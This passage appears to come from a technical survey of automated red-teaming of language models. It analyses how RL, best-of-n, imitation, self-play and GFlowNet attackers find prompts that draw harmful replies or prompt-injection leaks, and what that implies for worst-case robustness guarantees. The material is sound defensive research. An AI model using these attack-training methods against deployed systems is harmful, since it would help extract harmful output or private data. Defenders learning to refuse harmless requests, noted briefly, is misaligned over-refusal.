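Reinforcement learning supplies the substitute for the missing gradient, because it needs only a score for each sampled prompt. Hold the defender fixed, and write q₀ for the distribution of prompts from the reference model, where the attacker starts, and q_ψ for the attacker's distribution after training. A typical objective is

J(ψ) = E_{x∼q_ψ}[ℓ(x)] − τ KL(q_ψ‖q₀)

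This is the penalized inner problem of KL-robust training, with q₀ in the place of p. The identity behind the exponential tilt therefore applies unchanged:

J(ψ) = τ log Z_τ − τ KL(q_ψ‖q*), where q*(x) = q₀(x) exp(ℓ(x)/τ)/Z_τ

Only the last divergence depends on ψ, so the attacker does best by matching q*, the tilt of its own reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive this for fine-tuning in general in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference as a prior and exp(ℓ/τ) as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its weight on the highest-scoring text. They stress that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent this collapse, because the unpenalized objective does not reward variety.

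The identity also justifies fine-tuning the defender on the attacker's prompts. A small change in the defender's parameters also changes the optimal q*, but to first order this change in q* does not affect the worst-case value. The gradient of the robust objective is therefore the average loss gradient over prompts drawn from q*.

All this assumes that the attacker's reward equals the defender's loss, that q₀ is the distribution the developer cares about, that the attacker's parameters can express the optimum, and that training reaches it. Real attackers violate each of these assumptions, and each violation changes the ambiguity set.

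### Rewards that differ from the loss

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained an attacker to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. A classifier gave each reply a probability r of being offensive, and the attacker's reward was −log(1 − r) instead of r. For a prompt whose replies all score r, the optimal weight is then proportional to

q₀(x) (1 − r)^(−1/τ)

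They gave the KL penalty a weight α and the reward term a weight 1 − α, which at face value makes the temperature α/(1 − α). At α = 0.4, a prompt scoring 0.99 gains a factor of 1,000 over one scoring zero, and at α = 0.3 a factor of 46,000. With r itself as the reward, the factors would be 4.4 and 10. The logarithmic reward ranks prompts in the same order as r, but it makes the adversary much stronger and concentrates it on replies that the classifier is sure about. The adversary's optimal distribution still lies in some KL ball around q₀, although other distributions in that ball may have a higher average loss.

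Rewards often include terms that depend only on the prompt. If the reward is ℓ(x) + s(x), the optimum is proportional to

[q₀(x) exp(s(x)/τ)] exp(ℓ(x)/τ)

which is the ordinary tilt of a different reference. A bonus for well-formed prompts thus moves the centre of the ball towards well-formed prompts.

More serious gaps arise where the reward is low and the loss is high. The attacker of Paulus and colleagues gets no reward for provoking gibberish, so it has no incentive to raise the weight of prompts that do so. Classifier errors have the same effect. Perez and colleagues warn that false negatives can hide whole kinds of failure, and suggest lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, which produces more false alarms.

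### The reference as the centre of the set

The reference is rarely a model of user traffic. Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, then used it as the reference for reinforcement learning. In their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues chose a version of the model with its refusals removed, because the safety-trained original refuses to write attacks.

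In the running example, suppose that the reference writes only harmful prompts and sometimes produces the rewording E.

| Type | Loss | Nominal p | Attacker's reference | Tilt at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.348 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.260 |
| E | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.334 |
| Average loss | | 0.0333 | 0.333 | 0.766 |

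The tilt lies 0.98 nats from the reference. A KL ball of that radius around the reference contains distributions that put substantial probability on E, which no KL ball around p can do. But it contains neither p nor the hostile mix of users, because both include everyday requests, to which the reference gives zero probability. A real language model would give such requests a tiny probability, making the distance large rather than infinite.

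Thus 0.766 bounds the loss on attack traffic only, and a developer has to add the ordinary traffic separately. In the hostile mix, 20 percent of prompts are harmful. The distribution of those prompts alone is 0.27 nats from the attacker's reference, so it lies inside the ball. The loss on the whole mix is then at most 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.766 = 0.169, and the true value is 0.101. This calculation needs an estimate of the hostile share of traffic, which the attacker does not provide.

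### Attackers that fall short of the tilt

Reinforcement learning can stop far from the optimum. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the method of Perez and colleagues at a small scale, with an attacker based on GPT-2 Large. After reinforcement learning, the attacker drew offensive replies 4.15 percent of the time, compared with 3.71 percent for the model it started from. Another model, fine-tuned on successful prompts from a different source, reached 42 percent against the same chatbot. That model may have been so far from the attacker's reference model that the KL penalty would outweigh its higher success rate, but the result shows how little a weak attacker can reveal about the defender.

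Developers may also control the distance by stopping training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with halting training once the divergence reaches a threshold. An attacker halted at a threshold κ lies in the KL ball of radius κ, but it is not guaranteed to have the highest loss there. The same work cites a finding that, at equal divergence, explicit penalties yield higher scores from the scoring model without improving the quality those scores are meant to measure. If this carries over to attackers, a penalized attacker may score higher with the judge without causing more harm.

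Korbak and colleagues also point out that the tilt may lie outside the distributions that a network's parameters can represent. As with P-DRO, the effective set is only the part of the ball that the network can reach. Practical choices shrink it further. Perez and colleagues froze 64 of the attacker's 80 layers during reinforcement learning to save memory. They also sampled each token from only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. A rewording that needs an unusual token then never appears, even if the network gives it a positive probability, so the problem of missing support returns.

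When the temperature τ is low, an attacker can miss most of the tilted distribution q* with little loss in its objective. If it reproduces a tenth of q* by probability mass and never generates the rest, KL(q_ψ‖q*) is log 10 and the objective falls short of its optimum by τ log 10, which is 0.46 at τ = 0.2 and 0.12 at τ = 0.05. The attacker can therefore be nearly optimal by its own objective while leaving nine tenths of the worst-case distribution out of the defender's training.

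### Attackers that rewrite seed prompts

A seed-rewriting attacker controls only the rewriting probabilities ρ(x|s) and cannot change the distribution ξ of the seeds. With a KL penalty towards a reference rewriter ρ₀, the problem separates into one problem per seed, as Paulus and colleagues note for their own system. When the reward equals the loss, the solution is

ρ*(x|s) ∝ ρ₀(x|s) exp(ℓ(x)/τ)

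This has the same form as Wang and colleagues' Sinkhorn worst case, with ρ₀ as the kernel. The attacker's penalty applies to the same average divergence that the Sinkhorn ball limits.

Suppose that the seeds follow p and that the reference rewriter turns B into E one time in ten and leaves every other type unchanged. Before training, the average loss is 0.041. At τ = 0.2, the tilt multiplies the odds of E by exp(0.85/0.2) ≈ 70. The share of B that becomes E rises to 0.89, and the average loss to

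0.0333 + 0.09 × 0.89 × 0.85 = 0.101

The tilt uses 1.70 nats on each type B seed and none on the others, for an average of 0.153 nats. If the attacker could also change the mix of seeds, a KL ball of radius 0.153 around the reference's output would allow a loss of 0.133, partly by giving everyday requests less weight. The hostile mix of users happens to have the same loss as the attacker's prompts, 0.101, but the set excludes that mix because it changes how often each kind of request occurs. If fine-tuning reduced the loss on E to 0.10, the loss on the attacker's prompts would fall to 0.033, but the loss on the hostile mix would not change.

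The advantage of the fixed mix is that the developer can choose ξ directly. If the seeds come from real traffic, the set is centred on reworded user requests rather than on whatever a model told to attack writes. A system that uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds loses this centring on user requests but gets more practice on attacks.

The KL penalty also determines how many rewordings the attacker uses. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) notes that a Sinkhorn worst-case distribution has the same support as its reference measure. Likewise, the optimal penalized attacker uses every rewording that its reference can produce, with probabilities that depend on the loss. Without a penalty, it would use only the worst rewording of each seed, as in ordinary adversarial training.

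Checking that a rewriting preserves the seed's intent corresponds to the infinite transport cost discussed earlier. Paulus and colleagues give an unfaithful rewriting a reward of negative infinity, which removes it from the set. Liu and colleagues instead add a fixed amount to the reward when a classifier puts the rewriting in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless, and subtract that amount otherwise. This lowers the reward of an unfaithful rewriting by twice the fixed amount relative to a faithful one, but an attacker can still gain from it if the other rewards are large enough. Under this rule, the share of harmful traffic is no longer strictly fixed, since the attacker may rewrite some harmless seeds as harmful prompts.

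### Sampling, filtering and imitation

Many attackers use no reinforcement learning. The simplest samples n prompts from the reference and keeps the one with the highest loss, a method called best-of-n. For a prompt x, let F be the probability that a draw from the reference has a loss no higher than ℓ(x), and F⁻ the probability that its loss is strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two prompts have the same loss, best-of-n selects x with probability

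Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

The difference F − F⁻ is q₀(x), so factoring gives the likelihood ratio

q(x)/q₀(x) = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹

The sum has n terms, each at most 1, so best-of-n belongs to the capped set with α = 1/n, which is the set that defines CVaR. However, it doesn't reach the worst case in that set.

The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had used this expression as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues disproved that with a model that has two equally likely outputs. For that model, the divergence can never exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

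Best-of-n rarely gives the same distribution as the exponential tilt. When single prompts have very small probabilities, its likelihood ratio is close to nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the loss. This equals an exponential tilt only if log F increases linearly with the loss. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for continuous rewards. Under this condition, prompts become more common as their loss rises towards the maximum, whereas a usable defender has most losses near zero.

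Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by text length, tends to zero as the text gets longer, provided n grows exponentially with length. Their proof assumes that the reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring tokens. That assumption fails here because the harm in a defender's reply is not a sum over the tokens of the prompt. Soft best-of-n sampling avoids the condition on losses by choosing among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(ℓ/τ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL divergence between this method's distribution and the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

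When an attacker keeps the top k of N samples and N is large, the samples kept are the worst fraction k/N of the reference distribution. A CVaR adversary chooses this same distribution when its density ratio to the reference is capped at N/k. Hu and colleagues keep 16 of 1,000 generated prompts for each harmful behaviour, which gives a cap of 62.5 within each behaviour.

An attacker can also learn by imitation, which means fine-tuning a model on prompts that have already succeeded. If each prompt either always fails or never does, a perfect imitator produces the reference conditioned on failure. Like any restriction to a group, this has a KL divergence of log(1/v), where v is the failure rate. But a defender usually answers at random, so a prompt enters the training set with probability ℓ(x), and the imitator learns

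q(x) = q₀(x) ℓ(x)/v

This is an exponential tilt with reward log ℓ and temperature 1. Its divergence is below log(1/v) whenever failure is partly random.

The next table applies these methods to the running example, with p as the reference, so E keeps a weight of zero throughout.

| Attacker | A | B | C | D | Average loss | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized optimum, τ = 0.2 | 0.704 | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.159 | 0.45 |
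| Best of 100, exact losses | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.539 | 0.095 | 0.446 | 3.15 |
| Best of 100, one reply per prompt | 0.553 | 0.264 | 0.157 | 0.026 | 0.155 | 0.55 |
| Worst 1 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 4.61 |
| Perfect imitation | 0.541 | 0.270 | 0.162 | 0.027 | 0.159 | 0.58 |

Best-of-n with exact losses reaches a loss of 0.446, below the worst cases of 0.63 for the capped set and 0.556 for a KL ball of radius 3.15. If the attacker instead scores each prompt by a single random reply, most of the prompts it selects are everyday requests that happened to fail once, and the loss drops to 0.155. Scoring several replies per prompt would recover part of the difference.

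Imitation has the same weakness, but repeating it helps. If a second imitator learns from the first one's successes, its weights are proportional to q₀(x) ℓ(x)², and the average loss rises from 0.159 to 0.52. Each further round multiplies the weights by ℓ(x) again, which lowers the effective temperature.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) combines best-of-n with seed rewriting. A language model writes k variants of each example, such as paraphrases and versions with typing errors, and training uses the variant with the highest loss. This method replaces perturbations of embeddings, which worked less well on generative tasks. The worst of the k variants may not be the worst possible variant. With the one-in-ten rewriter from the example, ten variants of a type B seed include an E only 65 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.083. About 21 variants would match the tilt at τ = 0.2.

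### The experiments of Perez and colleagues

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared several of these attackers against a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The main attackers also used Gopher. The researchers first generated half a million questions with a plain instruction to list questions to ask someone, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. They trained the imitation attacker on the questions that drew offensive replies. The few-shot attacker wrote each new question after seeing five examples, sampled from the full pool using an explicit exponential tilt with temperature 0.1.

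The table gives two measures of diversity. Self-BLEU is the overlap in wording between a question and the others, so a higher value means less variety. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
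| Imitation | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Conditioning on failure, when the failure rate is 3.7 percent, would produce a distribution with a KL divergence of up to 3.3 nats from the original. If failure were a fixed property of each question, the attacker's success rate under that distribution would be 100 percent. Imitation reached 8.7 percent. The chatbot's replies were random, which lowers the success rate that even a perfect imitator could achieve. The attacker also trained for only one pass over the data, because Perez and colleagues wanted to preserve diversity.

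As the penalty fell, the attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded more often, but the variety of its questions collapsed between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35. At α = 0.3, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Raising the failure rate from the reference's 8.7 percent to 42.3 percent requires a divergence of at least 0.40 nats. Concentrating on one word can require far more. If one in a thousand of the reference's questions contained "invisible", reaching 78 percent would take at least 4.9 nats. A ball of that radius also contains the reference restricted to any group that makes up 0.8 percent of it. The attacker would have found one bad distribution in a very large set, and fine-tuning on its questions would mainly teach the defender to handle questions about invisibility.

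The few-shot method raised its success rate without this collapse. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, lowering the temperature for choosing examples from 1 to 0.001 raised the rate of offensive replies from 5.4 to 13.4 percent, while Self-BLEU stayed near 33. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 7 to 36 percent, so the attacker moved towards cruder provocations. At a temperature of 0.1, almost every example in the attacker's instructions was a past success, but only 9.8 percent of its new questions succeeded, so a very strong tilt in the examples produced only a mild tilt in the questions.

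### Three meanings of "the attacker's set"

The set an attacker covers may mean every distribution that its parameters can express. Zhang and colleagues call such an ambiguity set "generator-faithful" when it is restricted by a radius. Without that restriction, the set is nearly useless as a description of a large language model attacker, because the model could learn to write almost any single prompt every time, which makes the worst case roughly the worst prompt that exists.

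The set may instead be the short list of distributions that the attacker passed through during training, which are the only ones the defender has trained against. Because the average loss is linear in q, a bound that holds for every distribution on the list also holds for any mixture of them. The developer must measure that bound on the final defender, because a low loss against an early attacker was recorded before later updates changed the defender.

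A guarantee covers the distributions for which there is an established bound on the final defender's loss. These can be far fewer than the distributions the attacker can generate, and they can also include ones the attacker never generated. For example, if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its average under a distribution q is 0.01, then the average loss is at most 0.06 under every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 from q, whether or not any attacker could produce that distribution.

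Confusing these sets often leads to mistaking a lower bound on the worst-case loss for an upper bound. Any distribution that the attacker finds in an ambiguity set has a loss no higher than the set's worst case, so the attacker's result is only a lower bound. The guarantee from the first section requires an upper bound. A high loss against the attacker proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a low loss could mean that the defender is safe or that the attacker searched badly.

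A failure with probability one in a million under the reference can reach probability 0.095 within a KL ball of radius 1. An attacker that starts from the reference and draws 100,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of never seeing this failure. In that case it receives no reward that could steer it towards failing prompts, and the measured loss is zero, as it would be for a defender without the flaw. Fine-tuning can widen the gap between the measured loss and the worst-case loss in the ball, because hiding failures from the attacker lowers the measured loss as much as removing them does.

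Measuring the attacker's shortfall, τ KL(q_ψ‖q*), would require knowing Z_τ, and an estimate of Z_τ from samples can miss the same rare prompts that the attacker misses. Perez and colleagues say that a search that finds no failures is evidence only about the distribution of cases it tested, and that their method cannot find every critical oversight.

Random samples from the reference distribution give an upper bound on the worst case without any search. If 100,000 independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the failure rate under the reference is below 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence. The worst case over a KL ball of radius 1 is then at most about 13 percent. If the prompts came from a trained attacker instead, the same result would tightly bound the failure rate under that attacker's distribution but would give no bound for a KL ball around the reference.

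## Which prompts an attacker generates in practice

Almost any prompt lies in the formal support of an attacker that is a language model, but the defender trains only on the prompts that the attacker actually writes. If a type of prompt has probability v under the attacker, then n independent samples include at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, a developer needs

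n = log 0.05 / log(1 − v) ≈ 3/v

The effective support at n samples is therefore roughly the set of prompt types with probability above 3/n. The last column of the table uses n = 36,864, the number of prompts per training run that Tava (2026) reports in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*.

| Probability of the type | Samples for a 95% chance of one example | Chance of one example in 36,864 samples |
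|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97.5% |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 3.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 0.004% |

Training changes these probabilities, but it can reward only prompts the attacker has already generated. In the running example, suppose the attacker rewords a type B seed into E once in 1,000 attempts. A group of sixteen attempts on one seed then has only a 1.6 percent chance of including an E. Ordinary B prompts succeed 10 percent of the time, so 81 percent of the groups without an E contain at least one success. Most of the early reward therefore goes to successful ordinary rewordings, and the attacker may settle on a pattern among them before it ever tries E.

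### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is the tendency of a generator to produce a few patterns over and over. Many recent attackers learn by group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same seed. If r_i is 1 when attack i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the update gives that attack the weight

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A single success among 16 attacks gets a weight of nearly 4, and each failure gets about −0.26. The update makes the successful attack more likely, so similar attacks appear more often in the next round and collect more reward. If all 16 attacks are copies of one trick and all succeed, every weight is zero and nothing pushes the attacker to try something else.

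Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker in this way, alternating with a smaller defender. After 24 attacker updates, the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same harmful request had fallen to about 62 percent of its initial value, and the result was almost the same in all three runs. Over the same period, the success rate during training rose from 4 to 40 percent. In two runs, diversity first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its initial value before falling, so a developer who checked only early in training would have missed the decline.

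*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looks for the cause of the reduced diversity by repeating the training with a frozen defender and with a lower attacker learning rate.

| Training | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender learns too | 89% | 55% |
| Frozen defender | 50% | 52% |
| Defender learns, attacker's learning rate halved | 100% | 71% |

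A learning defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each row is a single run and the first two runs had already diverged before the first defender update could affect them. The slower attacker kept more diversity but was less successful.

By the end of the run with a learning defender, 83 to 88 percent of the attacker's training attacks began with the same four words. In the last six updates, those attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time, while attacks with other openings succeeded 52 percent of the time. The attacker had mostly stopped using a wide range of working attacks for an advantage of 10 percentage points.

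The exponential tilt may explain this. At a temperature of 0.2, an advantage of 0.10 multiplies a pattern's odds by exp(0.10/0.2) ≈ 1.6. Tava's KL weight of 0.005, treated as a temperature, multiplies them by exp(0.10/0.005) = exp(20), or about 500 million, and dividing the rewards by σ strengthens the tilt further. If the opening caused the higher success rate, an attacker that used it almost every time would be close to the optimum of this objective. In that case, a larger KL weight might restore the missing attacks, but better optimization would not.

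The measured loss of diversity also depends on the metric. The attacks' embeddings moved closer together while their overlap in three-word sequences stayed almost constant, so a check based on wording would have missed the narrowing. But part of the change in embeddings came from the attacks getting longer. After adjusting for length, Tava found that the attacker trained with a learning defender had kept 68 percent of its diversity, compared with the unadjusted figure of 55 percent.

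### Attackers that face changing defenders

If the defender learns to resist the pattern the attacker uses most, that pattern stops earning reward. Liu and colleagues tested how much this helps in Self-RedTeam, their system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They compared self-play with training only the attacker against a fixed defender and training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The seeds were 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless.

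The self-play attacks were 17.8 percent more diverse than those of the attacker with a fixed defender, by a measure based on sentence embeddings. The difference in tactics was larger. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3 percent of the attacks on the fixed defender fell under a single tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30 percent in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which discounts rarely used ones, was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker kept returning to the same few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seed was about something else.

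The safety comparison used test prompts from outside the training loop. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B when both kinds of training included some ordinary conversation data.

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
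| Harmful replies, HarmBench disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful replies, role-play attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack tests and about equally well on role-play attacks. The improvement also held against attacks that adapt to the defender. One attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 21.8 percent of the time before training and 10.8 percent after self-play. An attack spread over a whole conversation still succeeded 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent.

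More diverse attacks did not always produce a safer defender, though. A defender can evidently learn to refuse broadly from a narrow set of attacks. In the standard version of self-play, the attacker plans its attack in private reasoning that the defender cannot see. Without this reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks, yet the 14B defender was about as resistant as the standard one on most of the tests. The main drawback was that Llama models began refusing many harmless requests.

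Tava's attacker produced a narrower range of prompts as training went on, even though the defender was also learning, whereas the attacker in Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, stayed diverse. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Self-RedTeam updates both roles in every round and gives the attacker thousands of different seeds. Tava reused 96 harmful requests and trained the defender for only about 12 optimization steps after every second attacker update. Tava notes that more extensive defender training might change the outcome.

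*Active Attacks* (2025) changes the defender in larger, less frequent steps. It periodically applies safety fine-tuning to the defender using the attacks found so far, which removes the reward from regions the attacker has already explored. The method works with several reinforcement learning algorithms. The paper reports a more than 400-fold gain in cross-attack success, which is success against defenders trained on another method's attacks. A ratio that large depends heavily on how close to zero the earlier methods' success rates were.

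### GPT-Red and many defenders

An attacker can also be trained against several defenders at once. When Wallace and colleagues first trained OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, against a single defender, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against a population of models, including ones that resist different kinds of attack.

Each round begins with a task, a defender from the population and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker can change only one part of what the defender reads, for instance a search result. It tests drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version. If checks find that the attack breaks the rules, it earns zero reward. Otherwise, the attacker earns reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting while completing the original task. Both models learn from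 the result.

Access to the defender matters because it lets the attacker adapt its prompts to that defender. Suppose that two defenders both have a loss of 0.60 on type C, but the first has a loss of 0.90 on D and 0.10 on E, while the second has 0.10 on D and 0.90 on E. An attacker that can't tell them apart does best by always using C, because D and E each have an average loss of 0.50 across the two defenders. An attacker that can tell them apart uses D on the first and E on the second, so later training includes both. The results of Wallace and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight, where the attacks often failed.

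Revising drafts also extends the effective support. A few revisions to a draft that nearly works may produce a prompt that would take millions of independent samples to find. For the same number of queries, an attacker that refined its drafts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

In smaller controlled experiments, defenders trained by self-play became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against frozen attackers, whether or not those attackers had query access. At full scale, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and the entire domain of agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted 50 to 89 percent of the attacks in these tests.

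When GPT-Red generated new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4 percent succeeded. The researchers found, after correcting one grading error, that none of the competition's human-written attacks worked. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent.

GPT-Red or its precursors generated most of these test attacks, so the results mainly measure robustness to one family of attackers. The human attacks are more independent, but people wrote them against earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. The comparison with GPT-5.1 also reflects every other change between the two models, so it does not isolate the effect of the training attacks.

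### Rewarding novelty

A more direct way to prevent collapse is to reward the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. As the previous section showed, a reward term that depends only on the prompt shifts the centre of the ambiguity set. This novelty bonus also depends on the attacker's earlier prompts, so the centre keeps moving and no fixed set describes all of training.

A bonus for novel prompts has to be balanced against the reward for successful ones. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker bonuses for new wording and new meaning. The attacker found no successful prompts against two safety-trained models, Gemma-2b and Llama-2-7b. This can happen when successes are rare, because the attacker can earn the bonus immediately by writing unusual but harmless prompts.

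In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a bonus for attacks unlike a reference collection worked better. It slightly lowered the success rate on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on other kinds. With some settings, the bonus made training collapse for no apparent reason.

An attacker can also earn a novelty bonus without finding new weaknesses. *PIPETTE* examines two attackers for prompt injection, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that encourage variety in wording or embeddings. Both can earn the bonus by rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text while using the same strategy. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of training attempts and RL-Hammer on 33 percent, but fine-tuning on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender. It failed against 47.5 percent of the strongest unseen attacks, compared with 27.5 percent for the defender fine-tuned on RL-Hammer's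 attacks.

*PIPETTE* therefore defines novelty by strategy. It breaks successful attacks down into a dictionary of reusable components and rewards a new success when the existing components cannot explain it. Between 0 and 10 percent of adaptive attacks on one benchmark succeeded against the resulting defenders, depending on the model. The method also changes how the defender learns, so this result does not isolate the effect of the novelty bonus.

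### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, aim for a whole distribution instead of the best single prompt. They train a model to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

R(x) = q₀(x)^(1/γ) exp(E[log s]/β)

where s is a classifier's toxicity score for the defender's reply and q₀ is the reference model. When γ = 1, the target is the exponential tilt of q₀ at temperature β, with log toxicity as the loss. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the same log reward has this target too. The GFlowNet differs in how it gets there, by minimizing

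(log Z + log q_ψ(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned constant. If this error is zero for every prompt, the attacker's distribution q_ψ matches the target exactly. The prompts used in training need not come from the current attacker, so Lee and colleagues also use a store of earlier prompts and samples drawn at other temperatures. A rare success can therefore stay in training after the attacker has stopped producing it.

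The choice of β still matters a lot. In the previous section's example with the attacker's reference, using each type's toxicity score as its loss gives the following targets.

| β | B | C | D | E | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.541 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.255 | 0.323 | 0.423 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.746 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

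Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01 adds only about 0.1 to the average loss, but type D prompts nearly disappear even though they are almost as harmful as type E. Sampling in proportion to reward preserves variety only if the reward is not too steep.

Lee and colleagues found no setting that reliably gave both variety and a high success rate, so they added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for toxicity and natural wording, then trained a fresh copy of the reference model to imitate them. The final attacker gives the collected prompts roughly equal weight, so it no longer follows the tilt. The table shows how often attackers trained against Gemma-2b succeed on that model and on others.

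| Attacker | Gemma-2b | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-70b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The standard attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time. Its attacks succeeded on Gemma-2b and, by chance or because of a shared weakness, on Mistral-7b, but failed completely on most of the other models. The attacker with the imitation stage succeeded on all ten other models tested. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b to refuse each method's attacks. The copy trained on the GFlowNet and imitation attacks resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers, but the other copies still failed against the GFlowNet and imitation attacks.

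*Stable-GFlowNet* removes the learned constant Z, which is hard to estimate and can itself cause collapse. It trains the attacker on pairs of prompts so that the ratio of their probabilities matches the ratio of their rewards. The average error over pairs equals twice the variance of log q_ψ(x) − log R(x) under the attacker. If the attacker gives every prompt some probability, this variance is zero only when the attacker matches the target.

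The proviso concerns formal support, which again can differ from effective support. Suppose an attacker samples half of the target in perfect proportion and gives the other half a total probability of one in a million. The difference in log q_ψ − log R between the halves is 13.8, but the pairwise error is only 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 13.8² ≈ 0.0004. Training would look nearly finished even though half of the target was almost never sampled. The method keeps a store of high-reward prompts for comparison, but this helps only with prompts the attacker has already found.

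*Stable-GFlowNet* also lets attacks differ more from what the reference model would usually write. With no constraint on wording, the attackers produced gibberish that fooled the classifier. Multiplying the reward by the prompt's probability under the reference model prevented this but kept the attacks close to that model's usual output, and the pairwise method found only 20 distinct attacks. A filter that rejects prompts with very unlikely words raised the number to 108. Ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the differences are mostly noise, raised it further. The next table gives the number of distinct attacks in 1,024 samples, treating attacks with similar embeddings as one, and each attacker's performance after safety fine-tuning on GFlowNet attacks.

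| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks | Success after fine-tuning on older GFlowNet | After fine-tuning on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0% |
| With a novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 | 0.10% | 0% |
| Older GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.69% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.53% | 0.75% |

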